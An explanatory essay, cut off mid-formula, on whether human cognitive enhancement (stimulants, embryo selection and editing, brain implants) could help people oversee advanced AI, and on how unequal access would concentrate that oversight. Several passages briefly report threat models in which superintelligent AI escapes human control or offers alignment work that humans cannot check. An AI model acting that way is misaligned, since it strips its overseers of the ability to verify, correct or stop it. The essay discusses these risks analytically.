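# Unequal access to human cognitive enhancement and the oversight of advanced AI

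## The proposals to enhance human minds, and what keeping pace with AI would mean

Cognitive enhancement is the use of a drug, device or genetic intervention to raise the mental abilities of people who are not ill. Stimulant pills, brain implants and embryo selection by genetic test are all meant to do this. For decades people debated enhancement mainly as a question of medical ethics, asking whether it was safe and fair. AI systems are now overtaking people at one kind of mental work after another, and more recently some writers and companies have argued that people will keep understanding and directing these systems only by becoming smarter or by getting a faster link between their brains and machines.

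Whether cognitive enhancement could help humanity oversee AI depends partly on who would get it. If it reached only a few people in a few rich countries, it might add too little to humanity's ability to oversee AI, or it might leave oversight to that small group.

Concern about human control of AI became more pressing in 2026 and is no longer confined to a few theorists. In October, Saturnin Pugnet published *Phase Lock* (2026), a manifesto on brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that record or stimulate brain activity and link it to a computer. It starts from the premise that AI systems now write, code, reason and plan, and increasingly act on people's behalf. On 16 November, two advisory bodies of the European Commission, one for science and one for ethics, argued in a joint statement that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They called for "meaningful human oversight"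 and independent capacity to evaluate models, according to DG Humana's commentary on the statement, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). In a July interview for The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Elon Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to have lost control in ten. Musk has a large stake in the matter, since he runs both an AI developer and the implant company Neuralink.

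### Oversight and what it takes

Oversight means people checking what AI systems do and being able to correct or stop them. Enhancement helps only with the checking. Even a brilliant reviewer can't oversee a system without the authority to stop it. Ability still matters, because a less able reviewer may not know when to use that authority.

Oversight capacity is the amount and quality of checking that the available overseers can do. It grows when there are more overseers, or when they work longer, become more able, or get better tools. Keeping pace means that human overseers can still judge AI systems' work as the systems improve. If AI ability rises steadily and an enhancement gives people a single gain of fixed size, the gain delays the gap for a fixed time, and then the gap opens again. Nobody can calculate how long the delay would last, because human and machine ability have no common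 unit. It would still be temporary, which is why some of the proposals below insist on stopping AI development first.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population or across countries over time. An enhancement that works in a laboratory adds nothing to oversight capacity until it reaches overseers.

Whether a brain implant counts as treatment or enhancement depends on the person using it, since the same device is treatment for someone who cannot move and enhancement for someone who can. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) discusses surgical implants used for enhancement and lists inequality among the problems they raise, along with privacy and autonomy.

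### IQ points and the upper tail

Researchers usually state the size of a cognitive enhancement in IQ points. The makers of an IQ test give it to a large sample of people, compare each person with others of the same age, and convert the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

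Test makers fit the converted scores to the bell-shaped normal curve, so the share of people who score above T is 1 − Φ((T − 100)/15), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of people below a point on the curve. The share above T shrinks very fast as T rises. Small shifts of the whole curve have large effects in the upper tail, the high-scoring end of the curve. If everybody gained d points, the share above T would become 1 − Φ((T − 100 − d)/15).

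| Score | Share of people above it | Multiplier if everyone gains 5 points | Multiplier if everyone gains 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 in 6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 2.8 | 17 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 3.9 | 43 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 5.3 | 110 |

An average gain of 5 IQ points, which most people would barely notice in themselves, would almost triple the number of people above 145. Much of the enthusiasm for enhancement rests on this arithmetic. If the hardest work in science, or in checking AI, falls to people in the tail, a modest average gain would greatly increase the number who can do it.

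By the same arithmetic, if only some people are enhanced, they will be overrepresented among the highest scorers. If one person in a hundred, chosen at random, gains 15 points and nobody else does, the number of people above 145 rises by about 16 percent, and the enhanced 1 percent make up about a seventh of that group. Above 160, they make up three tenths. Their share would be larger still if the enhanced people were already more able than average.

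Calculations of this kind are uncertain for two reasons. IQ scores of 160 and above are more extrapolated than measured, because test makers have too few people in that range to calibrate them. IQ scores also predict performance in many jobs but don't measure it directly, and nobody has shown how much better a person with 15 more points would be at spotting a flaw in an AI system's work.

### Cleverer researchers, after a halt

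The best-known proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would kill everyone unless its makers first solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's companion site, makes their case for enhancement.

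Yudkowsky and Soares start from the view that alignment seems solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers, whose confidence that they have a solution is a poor sign that they do. They compare these researchers with alchemists, who felt close to turning lead into gold and couldn't tell that feeling from real knowledge. In most sciences, such errors do little harm because experiments expose them. With superintelligence, they argue, the first serious error would leave no chance to correct it.

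Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons against having AI do the alignment research. An AI able to solve problems that defeat the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and people would have no way of checking whether its proposed solution was safe. Enhancement would instead improve oversight by making the people who do the checking more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares also call people "pre-aligned", since even the cleverest share everyone else's basic social motives.

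Yudkowsky and Soares write of enhancing people to "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, but they don't say how large a step is. As a rough illustration, suppose Einstein's ability was one in a million, an IQ of about 171, and a step is one standard deviation. A person one step beyond him would be about one in 230 million, and some 36 such people would be alive today. A person two steps beyond him would be about one in 140 billion, and by the usual estimate only about 117 billion people have ever been born. Tests can't measure ability anywhere near these levels, but the figures imply that a government or laboratory could not recruit a team of such people and would have to create one.

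Yudkowsky and Soares most want enhanced people to judge their own ideas better, by noticing when they are rationalising and no longer expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they do not. Their model is Einstein, who reached general relativity from very little evidence. But Einstein also spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that did not work. His great ability did not reliably let him recognise when he was wrong, and it is a guess whether a further step or two in ability would. Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, and present it as the most promising of several options that deserve money and study.

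Yudkowsky and Soares are much firmer about the order of events. Enhancement, they write, is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They think even enhanced researchers probably could not solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race, and that the plan needs many of them working for years or decades. They therefore argue that the AI companies must shut down first. They do not expect enhanced people to keep pace with AI as it improves, and want its development to stop while people catch up.

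They are less clear about how many people would be enhanced. In one place they describe "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", in another "a large number of upgraded researchers". *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also from If Anyone Builds It, adds benefits that depend on many people being enhanced. Smarter people might write better treaties and rules for AI. And if human intelligence were advancing science and medicine quickly, there would be less excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI.

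They also concede that people may reasonably fear a power grab by such a group. They propose choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly, and putting them in an institution with well-designed incentives. This is sensible, but if ordinary researchers cannot check an AI's solution to alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, they cannot fully check the enhanced team's solution either. Everyone else would have to trust the team based on its character and record. That may well be easier than trusting an AI, which is enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, but most of the world would still have no part in the oversight.

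### Many cleverer people, and the reversal test

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on what its supporters call human intelligence amplification (HIA), wants strong enhancement for very many people. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an essay Benson-Tilsen published in November 2025 under the name tsvibt, describes "millions of geniuses" working on disease, ageing and much else. Benson-Tilsen agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI, and asks whether amplification would raise or lower that danger.

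The shortest argument uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord introduced in 2006 to check for bias toward the status quo. Benson-Tilsen argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that this is not really a proof, and the first premise is open to doubt. A somewhat less intelligent humanity would probably build advanced AI later, or never. Anyone who thinks AI is the chief danger therefore has a reason to reject that premise, whatever they think of enhancement in general.

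The test has another limit, which matters more for access. It concerns the level of ability, as though everyone moved up or down together, so it does not apply to a change that affects only some people. One can apply the reversal to the spread of ability instead, and ask whether narrowing the gap between the ablest people and everyone else would raise the risk from AI. The answer is not clearly yes, so the test does not support an enhancement that widens the gap. Benson-Tilsen seems aware of this, and claims that amplification would spread power only if it is widely available.

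A better argument in the essay is that greater intelligence would help people trying to make powerful AI safe more than people trying to build it. Those building it can fail many times and learn from each failure, while those working on safety may get only one attempt and so depend more on working things out in advance. Benson-Tilsen also expects that smarter AI developers would see the danger sooner, and that developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large number of obviously abler critics.

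An objection to this is that many of the people made smarter would go to work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen calls the objection valid, but replies that steering talented people elsewhere is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. This reply is weak because it could be made to almost any objection. Money and prestige draw able people into AI development, and a higher IQ would not remove either. Whether the benefits of enhancement would outweigh this effect is unsettled, and probably depends, as it does for Yudkowsky and Soares, on whether anything has slowed AI before the enhanced people arrive.

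### Linking brains to AI systems

Other proposals leave human intelligence roughly unchanged and try to improve the connection between brain and machine. The "bandwidth problem", as Pugnet calls it, is that AI grows more capable while people still direct it through keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet distinguishes alignment by control, which constrains the machine from outside, from alignment by integration, which couples human values and intentions directly to the machine. Pugnet thinks control can work for a few years but only integration will last. Brain interfaces are meant to support integration in three ways. The brain offers a design for an aligned intelligence, AI systems can learn human values from brain recordings, and the interface increases the bandwidth between brain and AI.

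This kind of integration falls short of oversight, because an overseer has to be able to stand back from a system, judge it and stop it. The more closely a person and a machine are coupled, the harder it is to tell whether a judgement is the person's or the machine's. If AI systems learned human values from brain recordings of the first few thousand people to use such interfaces, they would also learn the values of that group, which might not represent everyone else's.

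The companies are more restrained in their official statements than their founders are in interviews. In a 2018 television interview, Musk said Neuralink's long-term aim was "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly on digital intelligence. He called this a "democratization of intelligence" and thought it was about a decade away, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. In August 2024 he again described the goal as closer symbiosis through faster communication, according to Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*. Neuralink's website makes no such promise. In late 2025 it gave the company's mission as to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs now and "unlock human potential tomorrow", without mentioning AI. The company was then recruiting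 people with paralysis of all four limbs for a clinical trial.

Noland Arbaugh, the first of those patients, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and received a Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. The journalist Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge* that a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and that Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about it. This is a great gain for him, but it doesn't help with oversight, because people checking an AI system's work are seldom held back by how fast they can move a cursor. The hard part is following what the system has done, and an implant that reads intended movements doesn't make that easier. An interface that improved understanding would be a different device, and none is on the market. RAND Europe, a research institute, reported on 2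 November 2026 that no brain interface on sale had shown robust augmentation beyond normal human ability in real conditions, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026).

Merge Labs, a newer company, wants to avoid surgery in brain tissue. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send signals by ultrasound, and raise bandwidth by several orders of magnitude. Tom's Hardware, reporting the company's launch, described it as still in early research. Merge Labs' hiring page gives its long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because brain interfaces would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. OpenAI's chief executive,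 Sam Altman, is among the founders of Merge Labs in a personal capacity. Both companies describe a better way to use AI, but neither mentions checking or stopping AI systems. A device that made AI easier to use could as easily lead people to rely on AI more and check it less.

### A small team or a broad public

These proposals are all described as ways of keeping up with AI, but they have two different goals, and unequal access matters differently for each.

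One goal is a small expert team that solves the safety problem on everybody's behalf. Yudkowsky and Soares lean this way when they write of a crack team. If an enhancement existed, such a team could do its work even if only a few hundred suitable people had it and the other eight billion did not. Access would still matter in two ways. The first is selection. Yudkowsky and Soares want altruistic people, whereas a market selects people who can pay, or whose parents could. A public programme could choose differently, but somebody would have to run it and decide who qualified. The second is control. The team, and therefore whoever employed it, would hold most of the world's ability to judge advanced AI. Unequal access is thus built into the plan for a small team, and the worry is the concentration of oversight, meaning the share of oversight capacity in the hands of a small group, firm or country.

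The other goal is a broad public able to check AI for itself, as voters, regulators, journalists, auditors and ordinary users. Benson-Tilsen's argument needs something like this because it relies on the majority restraining the minority who would build dangerous AI. Musk seems to have a similar goal when he talks of democratising intelligence. Unequal access would directly undermine this goal. An enhancement that reached 1 percent of people would leave the other 99 percent no better at judging AI, and the tail arithmetic, which makes a small gain look so powerful when everyone has it, would mostly benefit that 1 percent.

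The independent evaluators whom the European advisers want are an intermediate case. A country needs perhaps a few hundred people able to test advanced models, so unequal access to enhancement between its rich and poor would do limited harm to that work. But unequal access between countries could leave most governments without enough evaluators of their own and dependent on the judgement of a few others.

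People who want enhancement to reach a broad public tend to assume that it will spread on its own. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver that people would resist a brain chip for a while, as they did the smartphone, and then give in once a colleague had one, according to a news article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) republished. Demand for implants may grow that way, but supplying them is harder than selling phones. An implant like Arbaugh's requires an operating theatre, a surgeon to open the skull and, for now, a robot that only one company makes.

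## What enhancement does in trials, what it costs and when it could arrive

The proposed methods are at very different stages of development. Pharmacies have sold stimulant pills for decades, and companies now sell embryo tests that include a predicted IQ. Scientists can edit embryos in a laboratory dish, though imperfectly. Surgeons have implanted brain interfaces only in patients, not in healthy people. The methods available today have small effects, and those that might have large effects either don't exist yet or would take a generation to produce enhanced adults.

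### Drugs

The drugs researchers have tested most often as enhancers are modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate, prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled trials that compared a single dose with a placebo. It expressed each effect in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be combined. The average gain was 0.12 standard deviations in 14 trials of modafinil and 0.21 in 24 trials of methylphenidate. Dexamphetamine, another stimulant, had no reliable effect.

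On the IQ scale those gains would be about 2 and 3 points. That conversion is generous, because most of the trials used short laboratory tasks rather than tests of reasoning. Some abilities improved more. Methylphenidate raised sustained attention by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 66th percentile. That might help someone who reads AI activity logs all afternoon, but the effect of a single dose in a laboratory is weak evidence about months of daily work.

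Enhancement drugs look less effective in trials with harder tasks. In *Not so smart?* (Bowman and colleagues, 2023), 40 adults took modafinil, methylphenidate, dexamphetamine and a placebo on separate days and worked on knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. On the drugs, participants spent longer and made more moves than on placebo, but they chose their moves less well and ended up with less valuable sets. A trial of 39 chess players by Franke and colleagues (2017) had somewhat similar results. Players on modafinil or methylphenidate thought longer about their moves and lost more games on time. They did no better than on placebo over all the games, though they did better in games that were not decided by the clock.

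People with lower baseline scores may gain more. Randall and colleagues (2005) found that modafinil helped student volunteers with an average IQ of about 106 but not those with an average of about 115. Bowman and colleagues found that people who scored above average on placebo tended to score below average on the drugs, and vice versa. Some of this must be chance, since people who were lucky on the placebo day would probably do worse on another day. A common biological explanation is that these drugs raise the brain's level of dopamine, a signalling chemical that works best at a middling level, so people who already have enough gain nothing or get worse. If so, the drugs would narrow the gap between people but would least help the able specialists who would check the most advanced AI systems.

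Price is no obstacle, since both drugs are long out of patent and a generic pill often costs a dollar or less in the United States. Millions of people already take them on prescription, so if the drugs could transform human oversight of AI, some sign of it would probably have appeared by now.

### How to calculate the gain from choosing an embryo

In IVF, a clinic takes eggs from the mother, fertilises them in a laboratory and grows the embryos for five or six days. It can then remove a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. A company uses that DNA to calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Embryo selection means using these scores to choose which embryo to transfer. It doesn't change any genes, so it can only produce a child the couple could have had anyway.

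The expected gain depends on the accuracy of the score and the number of embryos. Accuracy is the correlation, r, between the score and people's actual IQs. Among unrelated people, predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15r points. Embryos from the same couple differ less, because full siblings have only about half the genetic variance of the population. Halving the variance divides the standard deviation by √2, so their predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15r/√2, or about 10.6r points.

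The number of embryos determines how far the best one stands above the average. Statisticians have worked out the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a normal curve, in standard deviations above the mean. Call it E(n). It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is therefore:

gain = E(n) × 15r / √2

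| Embryos to choose from | r = 0.22 | r = 0.36 | r = 0.45 | r = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 11.3 |

The gain in IQ points rises in proportion to accuracy but slowly with the number of embryos. Going from ten embryos to twenty increases the gain by only about a fifth.

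Most published estimates fit this formula and differ mainly in r. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assumed that embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, equivalent to a score explaining half of all variation in IQ. On that assumption, the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points and the best of a hundred gains 18.8. No score was close to that accurate then, and none is now. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used data from 2016 and 2017 to set an upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten, reasoning that the common variants such scores rely on could explain about a third of the variation in test results.

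Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing embryos by the genetic scores available at the time could add about 2.5 IQ points. They also tested the method on height, which is much easier to predict, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only 7 of the families.

### What companies now claim, and what they charge

Scores have improved since then. Two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, offer embryo testing for intelligence, according to Martschenko and Trejo in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*.

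Herasight has the better evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score can look accurate among strangers because it partly tracks family background, so companies need to check whether it can also tell siblings apart. Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found a correlation within families of about 0.36. UK Biobank measured IQ with a 13-question test lasting a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different results. After correcting for that noise, the company puts the correlation with underlying ability at about 0.45. By the formula, the best of ten embryos would gain 6 points on the uncorrected figure and 7 on the corrected one. The correction is standard and seems reasonable here, since parents care about a child's ability, not their result on one short test. However,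 Herasight keeps how it calculates its score secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it and check the figure.

Nucleus makes a claim that sounds larger, a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of the ten, the gain over a randomly picked embryo, which is what couples would get without the test, is about 7 points, because the average embryo is halfway between the two. A gap of 14.3 points also requires a correlation of about 0.44, which is close to Herasight's corrected figure, but Nucleus has published less to support it. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025) reports within-family tests by Nucleus scientists of the company's scores for nine diseases, but not for intelligence.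 Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that geneticists have criticised the company's IQ predictions for low accuracy.

Independent estimates are a little lower than the companies' claims. A simulation of 100,000 families in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* found a gain of 6 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The same article compares this with the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two IQ tests taken a month apart. Parents would therefore not notice the gain in one child, but it could still matter across thousands of children, where random differences cancel out.

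Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* correctly objects that intelligence has no definitive set of genetic markers, but a polygenic score does not need one, since it adds up thousands of tiny effects. Martschenko and Trejo make a better objection, that scores work poorly for people whose ancestry is not European because most of the DNA data comes from Europeans. Herasight's own figures support this. In a sample of American children, its score kept about two thirds of its strength among African Americans and perhaps 60 percent among East Asian Americans, though the second group was small. A gain of 7 points for a family of European descent would be less than 5 for many others. The benefits would therefore be unequal even if every couple in the world could have the test for free.

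Assuming ten embryos is also optimistic. A clinic typically collects 10 to 20 eggs in one round of IVF, and only a few become embryos fit for transfer, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. With three embryos the gain is 3 or 4 points, and it shrinks if the best embryo fails to implant and the couple uses the next one. Even with ten embryos and the corrected accuracy, the chosen child would have only about a 70 percent chance of outscoring a sibling picked at random.

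Martschenko and Trejo put a single round of IVF at tens of thousands of dollars, with genetic testing adding thousands more. In mid-2025 Nucleus charged about $6,000 to test up to 20 embryos, while Herasight charged as much as $50,000. In late November 2026 the broadcaster Kim Komando titled an episode about Herasight's service *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*. Prices may well fall, since reading DNA gets cheaper every year, but the cost of IVF has changed more slowly.

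As a way of producing overseers, such testing would cost nearly $6 million for each extra person with an IQ above 145, before the cost of IVF. This assumes that 10,000 couples of average ability each had ten embryos and paid $25,000 for testing, which raised their child's IQ by 7 points. About 57 of the children would then have IQs above 145, instead of 14. Testing only couples who were already well above average would cost much less per extra person, but it would also concentrate the gain in families that already have advantages.

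No registry records how many couples have chosen an embryo by its predicted IQ, but the number is probably still small. The first child known to have been selected by polygenic scores was born in 2020, and her parents chose based on disease risk. Advertising is growing. Nucleus covered New York subway stations with the slogan "have your best baby" in late 2025, and Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that firms such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Britain, Germany and France have banned the practice, while no US law prohibits it. Martschenko and Trejo note that the bans have loopholes. Some British couples have used one by getting their embryos' raw genetic data from the clinic and sending it to an American company.

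### Editing embryos

Embryo editing would change DNA directly, so it could in principle give a child genetic variants that neither parent carries. But even a single change is hard to make reliably.

CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the cut. Early embryos repair such cuts poorly. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR in 2020 to try to repair a gene that causes blindness, the repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some embryos lost the whole chromosome. CRISPR can also cut in the wrong place, an error called off-target editing.

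A newer method, base editing, nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, a preprint from Egli's laboratory, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it on a gene that affects cholesterol and on a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin. In 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61 percent had the intended change to the cholesterol gene on both copies, 23 percent had it on one copy and 16 percent had no change. None of the 19 embryos given the editor as RNA, from which cells would make the editor themselves, got past the first few cell divisions, but about a third of those injected with the finished protein developed normally for several days.

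The main remaining problem was mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry an edit and others don't. Seven of the nine embryos that Jerabek and colleagues checked for it were mosaics. A clinic can't screen this out, because it can safely remove only a few cells and those may not match the rest. The preprint reported no large deletions of DNA. By the time *Nature* published the study on 9 September, the team had found some, though far fewer than with CRISPR, along with unintended changes near the target and elsewhere. Egli said embryos can't currently be edited safely for the clinic, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026).

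The number of edits an embryo can undergo also limits how much editing could raise intelligence. Egli told Zimmer that scientists could probably combine "three or four, maybe even five" changes in one embryo, but that there is a limit somewhere. A common variant among those most strongly linked to intelligence shifts IQ by roughly 0.3 points per copy. Changing both copies of five such variants would add 3 points at most, and less in practice, because an embryo usually has some of the favourable copies already. That is no better than choosing among three embryos. If each of the five sites were fully edited in 61 percent of cells, independently of one another, only about 8 percent of cells would have all five edits. Geneticists also do not always know which variant in a stretch of DNA causes the effect. They need to know this to edit an embryo, but not to calculate its genetic score.

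Rare variants with large effects might change this, as some enthusiasts hope. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a list of candidate variants at a conference in Berkeley in June 2025. But nobody has tested in people how adding one would affect intelligence or what other effects it would have.

Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has attached a rider to its spending bills every year for about a decade that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical trial of edited embryos, which in effect makes such a pregnancy illegal, according to Undark. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Even if the American rule changed, companies there could not use base editing, one of the newest tools, to make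 heritable changes, because the Broad Institute, which licenses it, forbids that use.

Several companies are working on the technology anyway. Preventive says it wants to correct serious genetic disease, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company has considered doing experiments in the United Arab Emirates. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 and that its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics, which aims to show that the benefits of editing disease genes outweigh the risks. Bootstrap Bio is the most open about its interest in intelligence, and its website includes the question of why only the smart should have access to smart genes.

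Companies that begin by preventing disease have a reason to move towards enhancement. Most couples who carry a disease gene can already avoid passing it on by testing their embryos and choosing a healthy one. A 2019 analysis that Undark cites estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples certain to pass on one of 19 single-gene disorders. That is too few to support much of a business. Berry made the same point in Berkeley with a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". After the June preprint, scientists also worried that the United States was becoming more accepting of editing to enhance embryos, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

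### Brain implants

No brain-computer interface has raised the reasoning ability of a healthy person. No trial has been designed to test whether one could, because the volunteers are people with paralysis or other serious illnesses, and surgeons have had no good reason to open a healthy person's skull.

Brain-computer interfaces have very few users. Neuralink had 21 people in its trials in January 2026, two years after Noland Arbaugh became the first. The best results so far are in restoring communication. Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded the attempted speech of a woman with a paralysing nerve disease at 62 words a minute, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words and getting about one word in four wrong. A year later, Card and colleagues (2024) reached 97.5 percent accuracy with another patient, at about 32 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at around 160 words a minute. In a test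 of how fast a person can select targets on a screen, Arbaugh has reached 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for a practised mouse user.

These devices give patients back some of an ability that healthy people already have. For a healthy overseer they would be a slower keyboard.

The closest thing to an enhancing implant acts on memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied people who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, to investigate their epilepsy. The researchers recorded activity there, then stimulated it with patterns modelled on each person's successful recall. Performance on a memory task improved by about 35 percent. The group was very small, the patients already had impaired memory, and the task tested memory for pictures, not reasoning. Still, the result suggests that an implant could one day improve thinking as well as movement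 or speech.

No company sells these implants, so they have no price. Bloomberg reported that Neuralink told investors in 2025 it planned to operate on 20,000 people a year by 2031, assuming $50,000 for each operation. Musk's companies often miss their deadlines. If Neuralink met this one and a later device improved reasoning, implants would have one large advantage over anything done to embryos, because surgeons could give them to adults who are already experts.

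### Counting the years

If a couple has a selected embryo transferred in December 2026, the child will be born around September 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Editing would take longer, but estimates of how much longer vary. Berry said in 2025 that with enough money somebody could probably implant an edited embryo abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in the same month that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that research to understand the risks would take much more than a decade.

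| Route | First pregnancy | First people aged 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | late 2026 | 2052 |
| Embryo editing, Berry's estimate counted from now | 2027–2028 | 2053–2054 |
| Embryo editing, Amato's estimate | 2028–2030 | 2054–2056 |
| Embryo editing, the professional societies' estimate | after 2035 | after 2061 |

Twenty-five is young for an overseer, since many scientists don't finish their training until about 30. The team that Yudkowsky and Soares want would then need years or decades to do its work. AI may well speed up the laboratory research on editing, perhaps by a lot, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

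Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter than that. Musk expects humans to have lost control of AI by about 2036, when a child selected today would be nine years old. His record on dates is poor, but there are more cautious forecasts. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, before the advances of the past three years. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Even that date is five years before the first selected children could serve as overseers. On either forecast, embryo selection cannot supply overseers for the period in which people most need them.

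Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments must halt AI development first. The question then is whether a halt could last well past 2052. If it began in 2027 and the first enhanced researchers needed 10 to 20 years to solve alignment, it would have to hold until the 2060s or 2070s. Restrictions on embryo editing have lasted for about a decade with the support of most scientists in the field, yet He Jiankui broke them. The world could absorb that breach because it affected a few children, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, a single breach of a halt on superintelligence could be fatal.

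A long halt would also give time to develop stronger methods than those now on sale. The researchers envisaged for such a halt, a step or two beyond Einstein, would have IQs of roughly 186 or more, but one round of embryo selection adds only about 7 points. Shulman and Bostrom proposed repeating the selection in the laboratory. Scientists would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryo, fertilise the eggs, choose again, and raise a child only from the last round. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds, each choosing one embryo in ten, could raise IQ by up to 65 points. Nobody has done this with human cells. The estimate also assumes that the scores used to choose embryos work as well far outside the normal range as within it, which nobody can test until such people exist.

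Without a halt, only methods that work on adults could arrive in time. If Anyone Builds It offers a reading list to scientists interested in enhancement. The list includes an argument by Chase Denecke (a co-founder of Bootstrap Bio) and a co-author that gene editing could raise an adult's intelligence, and speculation that brain interfaces might improve problem-solving. No one has tried either treatment. For now, an adult who wants to think better in order to oversee AI can take a pill that adds perhaps 2 or 3 points but may worsen their performance on the hardest problems.

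## Economic models of who gets new medicine first

Stimulant pills are the only cognitive enhancement with enough users for researchers to measure how it spreads. But researchers have found that vaccines, screening tests and operations usually reach richer and better-educated people first. They disagree about what happens next. If the gap closes within a few years, a broad public could still become better at checking AI, though later. If the gap reopens with each new method, the same people would stay ahead.

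### The heaviest users gain most

Goldman and Lakdawalla (2005) argue in *A Theory of Health Disparities and Medical Technology* that richer and better-educated patients benefit more when care gets cheaper, because they usually buy more of it. If one patient buys two units of care and another buys one, a price cut of $1 a unit saves the first $2 and the second $1. The argument holds whatever the reason they buy more, such as income, foresight or knowledge.

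The two economists had set out the mathematics in an earlier draft, *Health Disparities and Medical Technology*. In the simplest version, a person buys H units of health at a price of π each. Good health gives people more time, with diminishing returns, so H units yield H^γ units of time, where γ is between 0 and 1. Each unit of time is worth the person's wage, w. The person chooses H to make wH^γ − πH as large as possible, and the best choice is:

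H = (γw/π)^(1/(1−γ))

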